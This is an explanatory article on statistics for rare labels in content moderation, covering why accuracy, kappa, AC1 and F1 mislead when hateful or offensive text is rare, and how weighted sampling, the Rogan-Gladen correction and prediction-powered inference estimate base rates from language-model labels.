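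Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed offensive texts and false flags. At a base rate of 1%, the useful model catches 900 offensive texts but also raises 4,950 false flags, so it is worth using if a miss does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a false flag. At 0.3%, the harm must be more than 18.5 times as great. This trade-off may be acceptable if a flag only sends a post to a moderator, but probably not if it deletes the post.

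The same problem affects mean absolute error, for instance when the label is the share of raters who found a comment threatening. If a program predicts 0 for every text, its error on each text equals the label, so its average error is the label's mean. Suppose the average share of raters who see a threat is 0.01 and the average share who see an insult is 0.20. The program's error is then 0.01 on threats and 0.20 on insults. A model that uses the text to predict insults with an error of 0.05 appears five times worse than the program does on threats. In a list of errors for several labels, the rarest labels will usually seem the best predicted simply because they are rare.

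The repair is to divide the model's error by the error of the best constant prediction:

skill score = 1 − (model's error / constant's error)

A score of 1 means no error, 0 means no better than the constant, and a negative score means worse than the constant. In the example, the program that predicts 0 has a skill of 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0 on threats. Assuming that most comments get no insult votes, the model has a skill of 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 0.75 on insults. The best constant for absolute error is the median, which is 0 whenever more than half of the texts score 0. For squared error it is the mean, and the skill score is then the share of the variance that the model explains.

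With yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the useful model has an absolute error of 0.0505 at a base rate of 1%, while "always no" has an error of 0.01. The model's skill score is therefore −4.05. This seems too harsh for a model that catches nine offensive texts in ten. Part of the problem is that a plain "yes" is scored as if it were certain, when only 15.4% of the flagged texts are offensive, compared with 0.1% of the unflagged ones. If a researcher replaces each "yes" with 0.154 and each "no" with 0.001, the mean squared error is 0.0086, compared with 0.0099 for predicting 0.01 every time, which gives a skill score of 0.13. The model's answers therefore contain some information about which texts are offensive, though not much per text.

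### The kappa paradox

In 1990 the clinical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described what they called paradoxes of kappa. In the best known, two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a kappa near zero if one label is much more common than the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) reviews the many replacements statisticians have since proposed. The dispute is over whether kappa is wrong in such cases or the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

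*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters sorted 125 people into "positive" and "negative".

| | Rater B: positive | Rater B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: positive | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Rater A: negative | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The raters agree on 94.4% of the people, but kappa is −0.02. Gwet argues that any sensible measure should show high reliability here and that kappa must be overestimating chance agreement.

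Gwet also argues more generally that equally accurate raters can get very different kappas depending on how common positives are. Suppose two raters each correctly label 95% of positives and 95% of negatives, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time at any base rate. But their kappa is 0.81 if half the texts are positive and 0.14 if 1% are, and it approaches zero as the base rate does.

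Critics also object that kappa calculates chance agreement as if raters guessed on every item, which real raters don't do. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* points out that two experts may give most cases the same label because they correctly recognize that it applies, yet kappa treats this agreement as chance.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, defend kappa, the older measure. They argue that high agreement is easier to reach when one label dominates, and that a measure of agreement should account for this. If two raters each call 90% of items positive, they will agree on about 82% of items even if their decisions are unrelated. An agreement rate of 80% would be respectable with evenly split labels, but it is the lowest these raters can get, because each calls only 10% of items negative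 and they can therefore disagree on at most 20%.

Gwet's table supports the defenders' position more than his. One rater found two negatives and the other found five, but they agreed on none of them, so the data provide no evidence that either rater can recognize a negative.

The argument about the two 95% raters is harder to answer, because the example assumes they are good at the task. Yet at a base rate of 1%, only 16% of the texts each rater flags are really positive. A kappa of 0.14 understates the raters' skill, but it is a reasonable sign that their flags are unreliable. Kappa describes a set of labels on a particular collection of texts, so it doesn't measure a skill that carries over to another collection.

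Kappa can be high even when the base rate is low. If the model in the first example had a specificity of 0.999 instead of 0.95, its kappa at a base rate of 1% would be 0.90. Keeping its specificity at 0.95 and raising its sensitivity to 1.00 would only move kappa from 0.25 to 0.28. At a low base rate, kappa depends mainly on how the false positive rate compares with the base rate. When only 1% of texts are positive, a false positive rate of 5% produces about five false positives for every positive text.

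The prevalence paradox can easily become an excuse for a low kappa. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), for example, used a GPT model to label emotions in posts about how the QAnon conspiracy movement damages relationships. On a sample of 100 posts, the model and one human rater agreed about sadness 90% of the time, with an F1 of 0.946 but a kappa of only 0.260. The paper attributes the low kappa to the prevalence paradox, since sadness was present in 96% of the sample, and treats accuracy and F1 as better guides to the model's usefulness.

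The published figures imply that the rater found sadness in 88 posts and the model found it in 98, including all 88. Of the 12 posts that the rater considered free of sadness, the model labeled only two correctly. A program that always answered "sad" would have had an accuracy of 88% and an F1 of 0.936, almost the same as the model's. The low kappa was therefore justified, because the sample contained few posts without sadness and the model labeled most of those as sad.

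The second paradox arises when raters use a label at different rates. Suppose human raters call 15 of 100 comments offensive. Model A also flags 15, but only 5 of them are the same comments. Model B flags 35, including all 15 that the raters called offensive. Both models agree with the raters on 80 comments, yet kappa is 0.22 for A and 0.49 for B. Shankar and Bangdiwala think A should score higher, because flagging at a different rate is itself a kind of disagreement. The result seems less paradoxical given that B found all the comments the raters called offensive and A found only a third of them.

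### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

The simplest replacement for kappa is PABAK, short for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa". It sets chance agreement at one half whatever the data look like, so for yes-or-no labels

PABAK = (Pₒ − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2Pₒ − 1

PABAK is accuracy on a different scale and, despite its name, does not use the base rate. James describes an older coefficient, Bennett's S from 1954, that gives the same number when there are two labels. At a base rate of 1%, PABAK is 0.90 for the useful model and 0.98 for "always no".

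*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses PABAK to check a language model's annotations of how AI agents worked through research tasks. Three experts reviewed 25 of the agents' records. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of items, but their kappa was 0.067 because they marked nearly everything "correct". The paper reports PABAK to correct for this, and notes that agreement between the experts and the model was higher, at 95.7%.

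This last comparison is weak evidence. A kappa of 0.067 with 92.6% agreement implies that the experts marked roughly 96% of items "correct". Two raters who each assign that label to 96% of items at random will agree about 92% of the time, and a rater who marks every item "correct" will agree with each of them about 96% of the time. Both figures are close to the observed ones. The annotations may well be good, since the experts approved almost all of them, but the experts hardly ever agreed on which ones were bad.

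Gwet's coefficient, AC1, has a more careful justification. Gwet assumes that raters who know the answer give it and that raters who don't know toss a coin. Agreement can only be due to chance if at least one rater has tossed a coin, and in that case the two agree half the time. Gwet then has to estimate how often this happens, which nobody can observe, and uses 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' shares of positives. This is 1 if the labels are evenly split and close to 0 if one label dominates. Half of it is the chance agreement:

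AC1 = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

At a base rate of 1%, the raters label 1% of texts positive and the useful model labels 5.85% positive, so π is 0.034. Pₑ is 2 × 0.034 × 0.966 = 0.066, and AC1 is (0.9495 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066) = 0.95. For "always no", π is 0.005, Pₑ is 0.00995, and AC1 is (0.99 − 0.00995) / (1 − 0.00995) = 0.99. AC1 is therefore higher for a program that ignores the text than for a model that finds nine in ten offensive texts. This happens because Gwet's formula gives a lower estimate of guessing when labels are more lopsided, and a rater who says "no" to everything produces very lopsided labels.

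Vach and Gerke make the same complaint with a different argument. They find it counterintuitive that AC1's baseline for agreement is 2π(1 − π), the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. As a result, for a fixed agreement rate, AC1 rises as positives become rarer, while kappa falls. Two raters who each flag a random 1% of texts would have an AC1 of 0.98. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each call 90% of items positive and agree as little as possible, yet AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

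AC1 is usually higher than kappa, so using it can also give the same results a stronger verbal label. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters had kappas of 0.63 and 0.71 with a senior colleague, which count as "substantial" on the usual scale, but AC1 values of 0.89 and 0.93 for the same decisions, which count as "almost perfect". In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) likewise judge language models by AC1 using cut-offs from the kappa scale, 0.61 and 0.80. Vach and Gerke argue that this scale should not be used for AC1, and describe the pressure on researchers to switch from kappa to AC1 as an attempt at "whitewashing".

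The case for AC1 is stronger when kappa can no longer distinguish between groups of items. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) compared language models' judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search with people's judgments. They sorted the pairs of searches and documents into clusters by meaning and looked for clusters where models and people disagreed. In the many clusters where almost all documents were irrelevant, kappa fell towards zero, while AC1 still varied from cluster to cluster. AC1 in such a cluster mostly tracks how often the model wrongly labels a document relevant. This is useful to know, but the false positive rate would show it more directly.

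### F1, average precision and the area under the ROC curve

F1 leaves out the texts that both the model and the human raters consider harmless, so a model that always answers "no" scores 0. As the base rate drops from 50% to 1%, the useful model's precision falls, which lowers its F1 from 0.92 to 0.26. When positives are rare, F1 and kappa are nearly equal, so a researcher gains little by switching between them.

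The measures diverge when the positive label is common, as with sadness in the QAnon posts. If the researchers had treated "not sad" as the positive label, the same answers would have given an F1 of 0.29 instead of 0.946. Some studies also report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of both labels, weighted by how common each label is. In the study by Yamoah and colleagues, the weighted F1 on the full set was 0.92, but the F1 for the studies to include was 0.05.

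Two other measures need a score for each text instead of a yes or no, such as the probability a model assigns to "yes". The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. If the useful model only answers "yes" or "no", the positive scores higher in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of pairs and ties in 14%, so the AUC is 0.925. Because each pair has one positive and one negative, the base rate doesn't affect AUC, which makes it suitable for comparing a model's skill across collections. But with the same AUC of 0.925, this model produces 5.5 false flags for each correct one at a base rate of 1%, and 18.5 at 0.3%.

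Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each positive, going down the model's ranking from the highest score. At a base rate of 1%, nine tenths of the positives are in the flagged group, where precision is 0.154. The rest are found only by going through the whole collection, where precision is 0.01. Average precision is therefore 0.9 × 0.154 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.14. A ranking without any information scores the base rate, 0.01 here, so 0.14 shows real skill on a rare label, although it would be a very poor score on a common one.

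| Measure | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.3% | "Always no" at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.50 |
| PABAK | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

PABAK and AC1 are the only measures in the table that place "always no" above the useful model, a fault they share with accuracy.

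### When human raters make mistakes

So far the human labels have counted as correct. But raters misread posts, lose concentration and click the wrong button, and on a rare label even a few such slips matter a great deal. (Honest dissent is not a mistake. A post is "really" hateful here if the wider pool of raters, reading with care, would call it that.)

Suppose 300 of 100,000 posts (0.3%) are hateful. Raters recognize 90% of these and wrongly mark 1% of the others, so they are right about 99% of the time and would pass most quality checks. But they record 270 hateful posts and 997 harmless ones as positive, so only 21% of the 1,267 recorded positives are correct. The recorded base rate is 1.27%, more than four times the true one.

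These labels distort the assessment of models. A perfect model would flag exactly the 300 hateful posts. Measured against the recorded labels, its precision would be 0.90, but its recall would be only 270 / 1,267 = 0.21 and its kappa 0.34. A researcher would conclude that the model misses four fifths of hate speech. A worse model that made the same mistakes as the raters, such as treating every swear word as hateful, could easily score higher.

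Using several raters per post helps if their mistakes are independent. With a majority vote of three, the false positive rate drops from 1% to 0.03%, because two raters have to make the same mistake, and 91% of the recorded positives are real. Voting helps much less if the posts themselves cause the mistakes. If half of the false positives come from posts that mislead every rater, such as quotations of abuse shown without their context, only 37% of the majority's positives are real. Irony and reclaimed slurs probably produce many such cases, so the true share is likely to be between 37% and 91%.

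### What to report

The most useful thing a study can publish is the full table of counts: how many texts both sides called positive, how many both called negative, and how many each side alone called positive. Readers can calculate every measure for yes-or-no labels from these four numbers. If a paper omits them, readers can recover them only if it gives enough other figures, as with the QAnon posts.

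If there is room for only two summary figures, they should be agreement on positives and agreement on negatives, which Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed as their own answer to the paradox:

positive agreement = 2 × both positive / (2 × both positive + disagreements)

negative agreement = 2 × both negative / (2 × both negative + disagreements)

Positive agreement is the same as F1. At a base rate of 1%, the useful model has a positive agreement of 0.26 and a negative agreement of 0.97, while "always no" has 0 and 0.995. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends these two measures over kappa on the grounds that they give doctors the information they want. In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, for example, positive agreement averaged 0.25 and negative agreement 0.97. Any single figure would have hidden either the clinicians' poor agreement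 about which findings were present or their very good agreement about which were absent.

Each figure also needs a confidence interval, as James recommends for all measures of agreement. The width of the interval for sensitivity depends on the number of positives, not the size of the collection. Yamoah and colleagues tested their model on 8,277 abstracts, but its sensitivity of 91% was calculated from the 34 positives, so the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 97%.

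In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to sort Reddit posts about harm from AI, and two researchers marked samples of its labels as correct or incorrect. On three of the six kinds of label, the researchers agreed with each other on 75% to 87.5% of items, but kappa was 0.000, while AC1 was between 0.68 and 0.86.

The kappas of zero were unavoidable, because in each case one researcher had marked every item "correct". For the label that recorded how serious the harm seemed, one researcher accepted all eight items and the other accepted seven. Observed agreement is 7/8, and chance agreement is also 7/8 (1 × 7/8 + 0 × 1/8). Kappa is zero whenever one rater uses a single label, so this result is not evidence that the researchers judged badly. With only eight items, the 95% interval for their agreement rate runs from about 53% to 98%, so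 an AC1 of 0.86 is not evidence that they judged well either.

In a larger sample from the same study, the two researchers checked whether 100 of the model's summaries included the main harm in the original post. They agreed on 93, with a kappa of 0.19 and an AC1 of 0.92. Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the paradox and consider the AC1 sounder. These figures imply that the researchers both accepted 92 summaries, both rejected one, and disagreed on seven. Positive agreement is therefore 0.96 and negative agreement is 0.22. The researchers agreed on only one of the eight summaries that either of them considered incomplete.

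## Testing a model on labels that are rare in practice

When a label applies to 0.3% of texts, a random sample of 1,000 contains about three positives on average, and one such sample in twenty contains none. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, a researcher needs about 138 positives, so people must label about 46,000 random texts. Few projects can label that many, so most use test sets in which positives are far more common than in ordinary traffic.

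Researchers can enrich a test set with abusive texts by searching for slurs and other words typical of abuse, or by sampling where abuse is likely, as Wulczyn and colleagues did when they added comments by blocked users. Precision and kappa measured on an enriched set do not carry over to ordinary traffic, because both depend on the base rate. Sensitivity and specificity may not carry over either, because the texts are different. A keyword search finds hate that contains the keywords, which is probably the easiest kind to recognize, so measured sensitivity may be too high. The harmless texts it finds contain the same words and are harder to classify than ordinary harmless texts, so measured specificity may be too low.

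*HateDay* (2024) measured how much hate speech detectors' scores depend on the test set. Average precision was 87.2% on short cases written to test particular abilities, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on tweets representing an ordinary day, of which about 0.7% were hateful. Scores on sets where hateful content is overrepresented are therefore a poor guide to performance on real traffic. However, average precision falls as hateful content becomes rarer, even if a model's skill stays the same, so the drop does not prove that the detectors were worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

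### A day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, used a larger set of 540,000 tweets from an archive of all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022. For each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random. They drew another 15,000 with probability proportional to the likes, replies, retweets and quotes each had received in its first ten minutes.

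Only the random samples can be used to estimate the base rate. In the eight language samples, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, or 0.29%. Someone who reads 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one about every two days.

Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. Each batch of 2,500 included four planted positives, and raters who missed any of them had to redo the batch. The lead author also checked every tweet that at least one rater had called hateful. This removed false positives but could not catch hateful tweets that all three raters missed, so the true base rate may be somewhat higher.

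The check also gives one person a large influence on the labels. Of the 423 hateful tweets for which the study reports vote counts, 169 (40%) had only one vote out of three, so a simple majority vote would have left them out.

The researchers then tested GPT-5.1, widely used open models, and Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw that scores texts for toxicity. Perspective's score for attacks on identity had the highest average precision in all eight languages.

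| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Base rate | Perspective's average precision | Kappa among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | 0.36 |
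| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | 0.65 |

Perspective scored nearly 60 times better than a random ranking in English and about 200 times better in Portuguese, but only four times better in Turkish. (A random ranking scores the base rate.) Perspective was evidently just bad at ranking Turkish tweets, since Turkish had the second-highest base rate and the highest kappa, so neither rarity nor disagreement among raters can explain the result. All these figures are rough because there were so few positives. In *HateDay*, Perspective's average precision on Kenyan tweets was 9.1%, plus or minus 6.1 percentage points.

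No cut-off on the supervised models' scores gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, since superseded, gave a yes-or-no answer for each tweet and achieved high recall only with very low precision. When only 0.29% of tweets have the label, wrongly flagging even 1% of the others is enough to make precision very low.

Some of GPT-5.1's false positives may also come from the prompt, which counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate. The raters' definition required a direct attack on a protected group or the promotion of violence against one.

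### Ranking tweets for human review

Perspective was more useful for deciding which tweets people should read first. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. *HateDay* gives a formula for the share of tweets that people must review to reach a given recall:

share reviewed = recall × base rate / precision

Rearranging this gives a precision of 0.5 × 0.29% / 3.2% = 4.5% at that cut-off. Moderators who read the top 3,200 of 100,000 tweets would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones, or one in every 22 tweets, compared with one in every 345 if they read at random.

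The same scores can therefore be useful for ranking tweets but too imprecise for automatic removal. A hateful tweet ranks near the top if it scores above most non-hateful tweets. But there are 344 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one, so precision is low unless hateful tweets score above nearly all of them.

Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Tonneau and colleagues fairly treat these as the main source of false positives, but some false positives are unavoidable at that cut-off. If only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, at least 42% of the top 0.5% will be non-hateful even with a perfect ranking.

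The researchers also simulated a system in which three moderators review each of the highest-ranked tweets. They ranked tweets by both predicted hatefulness and early engagement, since a tweet that nobody sees does less harm. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the system would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% would cost 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. These figures assume that moderators recognize every hateful tweet they review, which is optimistic given how often the study's own raters disagreed. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had actually disappeared from Twitter five months later.

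### Rare labels and difficult labels

Raters also marked scams and adult content in part of the sample. Their raw agreement was above 97% for both, but kappa averaged 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. A majority of raters marked only 148 of 80,000 tweets as scams, compared with 1,268 as adult content. Tonneau and colleagues say that scams are also harder to label consistently, so rarity does not explain the whole gap in kappa.

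The vote counts support them.

| | At least one vote | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 955 | 148 | 34 |
| Adult content | 2,037 | 1,268 | 797 |

Of the tweets that at least two raters labeled as scams, 23% got that label from every rater. For adult content, the figure was 63%. Rarity lowers kappa mainly through false positives from a single rater, which this comparison excludes. If raters decide independently and each recognizes a share s of the positives, they will be unanimous on s / (3 − 2s) of the positives that at least two of them label. The observed figures then imply that each rater recognized about 47% of scams and 84% of adult content. Raters' decisions are probably not fully independent, but the difference between the two labels is too large to attribute to rarity.

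### Sampling by model score

Researchers can find more positives with the same amount of human labelling if they use a model to choose the texts. Suppose 300 of 100,000 texts are hateful, and the example model, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, has labelled all 100,000. The researchers randomly draw 500 texts from those the model flagged and 500 from the rest, and have people label all 1,000.

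| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 5,255 | 94,745 |
| Hateful texts | 270 | 30 |
| Texts that people label | 500 | 500 |
| Hateful texts expected among them | 25.7 | 0.16 |
| Weight of each labelled text | 10.5 | 189.5 |

The sample should contain about 26 hateful texts, compared with three in a purely random sample of the same size. But flagged texts are overrepresented, so the researcher must weight each text by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged text had a 500 in 5,255 chance of selection, so it counts as 10.5 texts, while an unflagged one counts as 189.5. To estimate the total number of hateful texts, the researcher adds up the weights of those that people labelled hateful. On average this gives 25.7 × 10.5 + 0.16 × 189.5, which is 300 apart from rounding.

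Any single estimate can be far from this average. In 85% of samples, the unflagged group contains no hateful texts, so the estimate is about 270 and the model seems to have missed none. If the group contains one, that text adds 189.5, raising the estimate to about 460, and the model's sensitivity appears to be 59%.

The standard error is 92 texts, compared with 173 for a random sample of 1,000. A random sample would need about 3,600 labeled texts to get the error down to 92. But 68% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged group, which contains only a tenth of the positives.

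Moving more of the labelling to the unflagged group hardly helps, since even the best split gives a standard error of 90. Dividing that group by score can help more. Suppose 25 of the 30 missed texts are among the 10,000 with scores just below the cut-off. If people label the 500 flagged texts, 250 of these 10,000 and 250 of the lowest-scoring texts, the standard error falls to 73.

Weighting can't correct for texts that had no chance of being selected. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, two thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in their first ten minutes, so they could not appear in the engagement-weighted sample. A keyword search likewise misses hateful posts that contain none of its keywords.

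*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to estimate the share of users' views that go to content breaking a policy. The system samples content with high risk scores or many views more heavily, then weights the results to remove the bias this causes. A language model labels the sample in place of people, and staff check its accuracy against a set of trusted labels. The weighting doesn't correct the model's labelling mistakes.

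### Estimating a base rate from model labels

Those mistakes can be very large relative to a rare label. The example model flags 5.255% of texts when only 0.3% are hateful, so simply counting its flags would give an estimate more than 17 times too high. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models. It takes the formula for the share of texts a model flags, which also appeared in the calculation of kappa, and solves it for the base rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

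base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example model, this gives (0.05255 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.00255 / 0.85 = 0.003, which is the correct rate of 0.3%.

The trouble is that the researcher has to know the specificity almost exactly.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.945 | −0.3% |
| 0.950 | 0.3% |
| 0.955 | 0.9% |

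An error of half a percentage point can triple the estimate or make it negative. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 0.80 instead of 0.90 only raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.34%.

Measuring specificity to within half a point takes about 7,300 human-labelled harmless texts. Estimating the base rate to within 0.1 points would take about 250,000. People could reach the same precision by labelling 11,500 random texts and counting the positives. For a label this rare, correcting the model's count therefore takes more labelling than not using the model, unless the model has very few false positives or its error rates are already well known. With a specificity of 0.999, about 4,700 harmless texts would be enough.

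Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which introduces bias. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the corrected estimate was too high when the true rate was 5% or less and specificity was 0.95 or less. Most of the bias came from cutting off the negative values, which would otherwise have balanced the overestimates.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how uncertain an estimate of specificity can be. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a calibration set, the model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2% with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%. If it had called 10% of all pairs similar, the corrected share could have been anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The study properly accounts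 for this uncertainty by recalculating the correction 10,000 times with different plausible error rates.

The correction also requires the model to flag at least some cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked an AI agent's conversations for failures flagged none in one batch, and no adjustment can turn zero flags into an estimate of how many failures it missed. Even where it did flag some, its sensitivity was only about 0.2, so the true number of failures was probably several times higher than the number flagged.

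The estimate also depends on sensitivity and specificity being the same in the new collection as in the texts used to measure them. Error rates from a keyword-based test set may well be wrong for ordinary traffic, and at a low base rate a small difference in specificity is enough to make the estimate badly wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by taking a small random sample from the collection itself and having people label it. In the form given by *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimate is

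human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the collection − model's share in the sample)

Suppose human raters label 0.4% of a sample hateful, and the model flags 6% of that sample but only 5.3% of the whole collection. The sample apparently contains too many texts of the kind the model flags, so the human figure is probably too high, and the formula lowers it. If the model flags too many texts everywhere, the excess raises both of its percentages and cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

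The number λ determines how much the model's labels count. At 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at 1 it applies the full correction, as in the original method. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced a way to choose λ from the data. If the model has labelled far more texts than people have, the best value is the covariance between human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels.

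The choice of λ matters a great deal when positives are rare. For the example model at a base rate of 0.3%, setting λ to 1 makes the variance about 16 times larger than with human labels alone, because false positives add noise. The best λ is about 0.05, which reduces the variance by only 4%. At that setting, 1,000 human labels give the same precision as about 1,045 human labels alone, however many model labels are added. If the model had a specificity of 0.999, the reduction would be 66%, and the same 1,000 labels would be equivalent to about 2,900.

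The method is still useful because it guards against trusting the model too much. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced it, also calculated confidence intervals that treated model predictions as real measurements. These intervals missed the true value in all the paper's applications.

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested the method on offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN. They used GPT-5.2's ratings and 200 human ratings to estimate the average rating given by each of three age groups, and repeated this 20 times. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true average about 95% of the time.

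| | Offensiveness: intervals containing the true average | Politeness: intervals containing the true average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 11.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with a few labelled examples | 53.3% | 91.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 95.0% | 95.0% |

For offensiveness, the correction also cut the average error from 20.1 percentage points with zero-shot labels to 3.9. For politeness, where GPT-5.2's averages were already close, it cut the error only from 7.5 to 6.4.

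Mehrotra and colleagues did not compare these results with estimates from the 200 human ratings alone, so it is unclear how much GPT-5.2's labels helped. With the best λ and plenty of model labels, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between human and model ratings. Each human rating here came from one person, and single-rater reliability for offensiveness in POPQUORN is about 0.3. Even a model that perfectly predicted every comment's average rating would therefore reduce the variance by only about 30%. With such a model, 200 human ratings would give an estimate about as precise as roughly 290 human ratings alone.

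## Offensiveness and politeness compared

POPQUORN allows the closest comparison between offensiveness and politeness, because raters scored both from 1 to 5 and researchers have given both tasks to the same models. But the raters scored offensiveness in Reddit comments and politeness in office emails, so if models agree with raters more on one label than the other, the type of text may be part of the reason.

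### How people rated the two labels

Raters agreed more about politeness (alpha = 0.43) than about offensiveness (alpha = 0.29). Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, also report the mean and standard deviation of the texts' average ratings. Together with alpha, these figures are enough to split the variance of the ratings into a part that raters share and a part that is individual to each rater.

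| | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1.88 | 3.31 |
| Standard deviation of average ratings | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Variance of the shared part | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Variance of personal remainders | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Highest possible correlation with one rater | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Highest possible correlation with the average | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The remainders are similar in size, so raters differ over a typical email almost as much as over a typical comment. Agreement is higher for politeness largely because the emails vary more. Some of that variation comes from combining original emails, which averaged 2.8, with rewritten ones, which averaged 3.6. This adds 0.37 × 0.63 × 0.8² = 0.15 to the variance. Without it, the shared part would be about 0.54 and the reliability of a single politeness rating about 0.37, much closer to the figure for offensiveness.

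A narrow spread also lowers a model's correlation with people. If a model's estimates differed from the shared part by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.7 points on both tasks, its correlation with the average ratings would be 0.61 for offensiveness and 0.70 for politeness. Dividing by the ceilings in the table corrects for human disagreement and gives 0.69 and 0.77. Most of the gap remains, and the remaining gap comes entirely from the difference in spread. A correlation 0.1 higher for politeness would therefore be weak evidence that models judge politeness better.

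The rate of exact matches with individual raters can instead be higher for offensiveness than for politeness, because so many comments got the lowest score. The individual offensiveness ratings have a mean of 1.88 and a total variance of about 1.54, so at least 48% of them must be 1. A program that always answered "1" would match about half of them or more.

Offensiveness also has a human benchmark. Pei and Jurgens took their comments from an earlier dataset, in which other raters had picked the most and least offensive comments from small sets. The average scores from the two datasets correlated at 0.67. A model that correlated at 0.67 with the POPQUORN averages on these comments would fall well short of the ceiling of 0.88, but it would match those averages as well as the earlier raters did using a different method.

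### Which label models match better

Sun and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4 and several small open models, all long since superseded. The prompt asked how a person would rate each text from 1 to 5. For four of the models, rewording the prompt made little difference to how well their ratings correlated with the human averages for either offensiveness or politeness. The main analysis compares the models' errors across groups of raters, not between the two labels.

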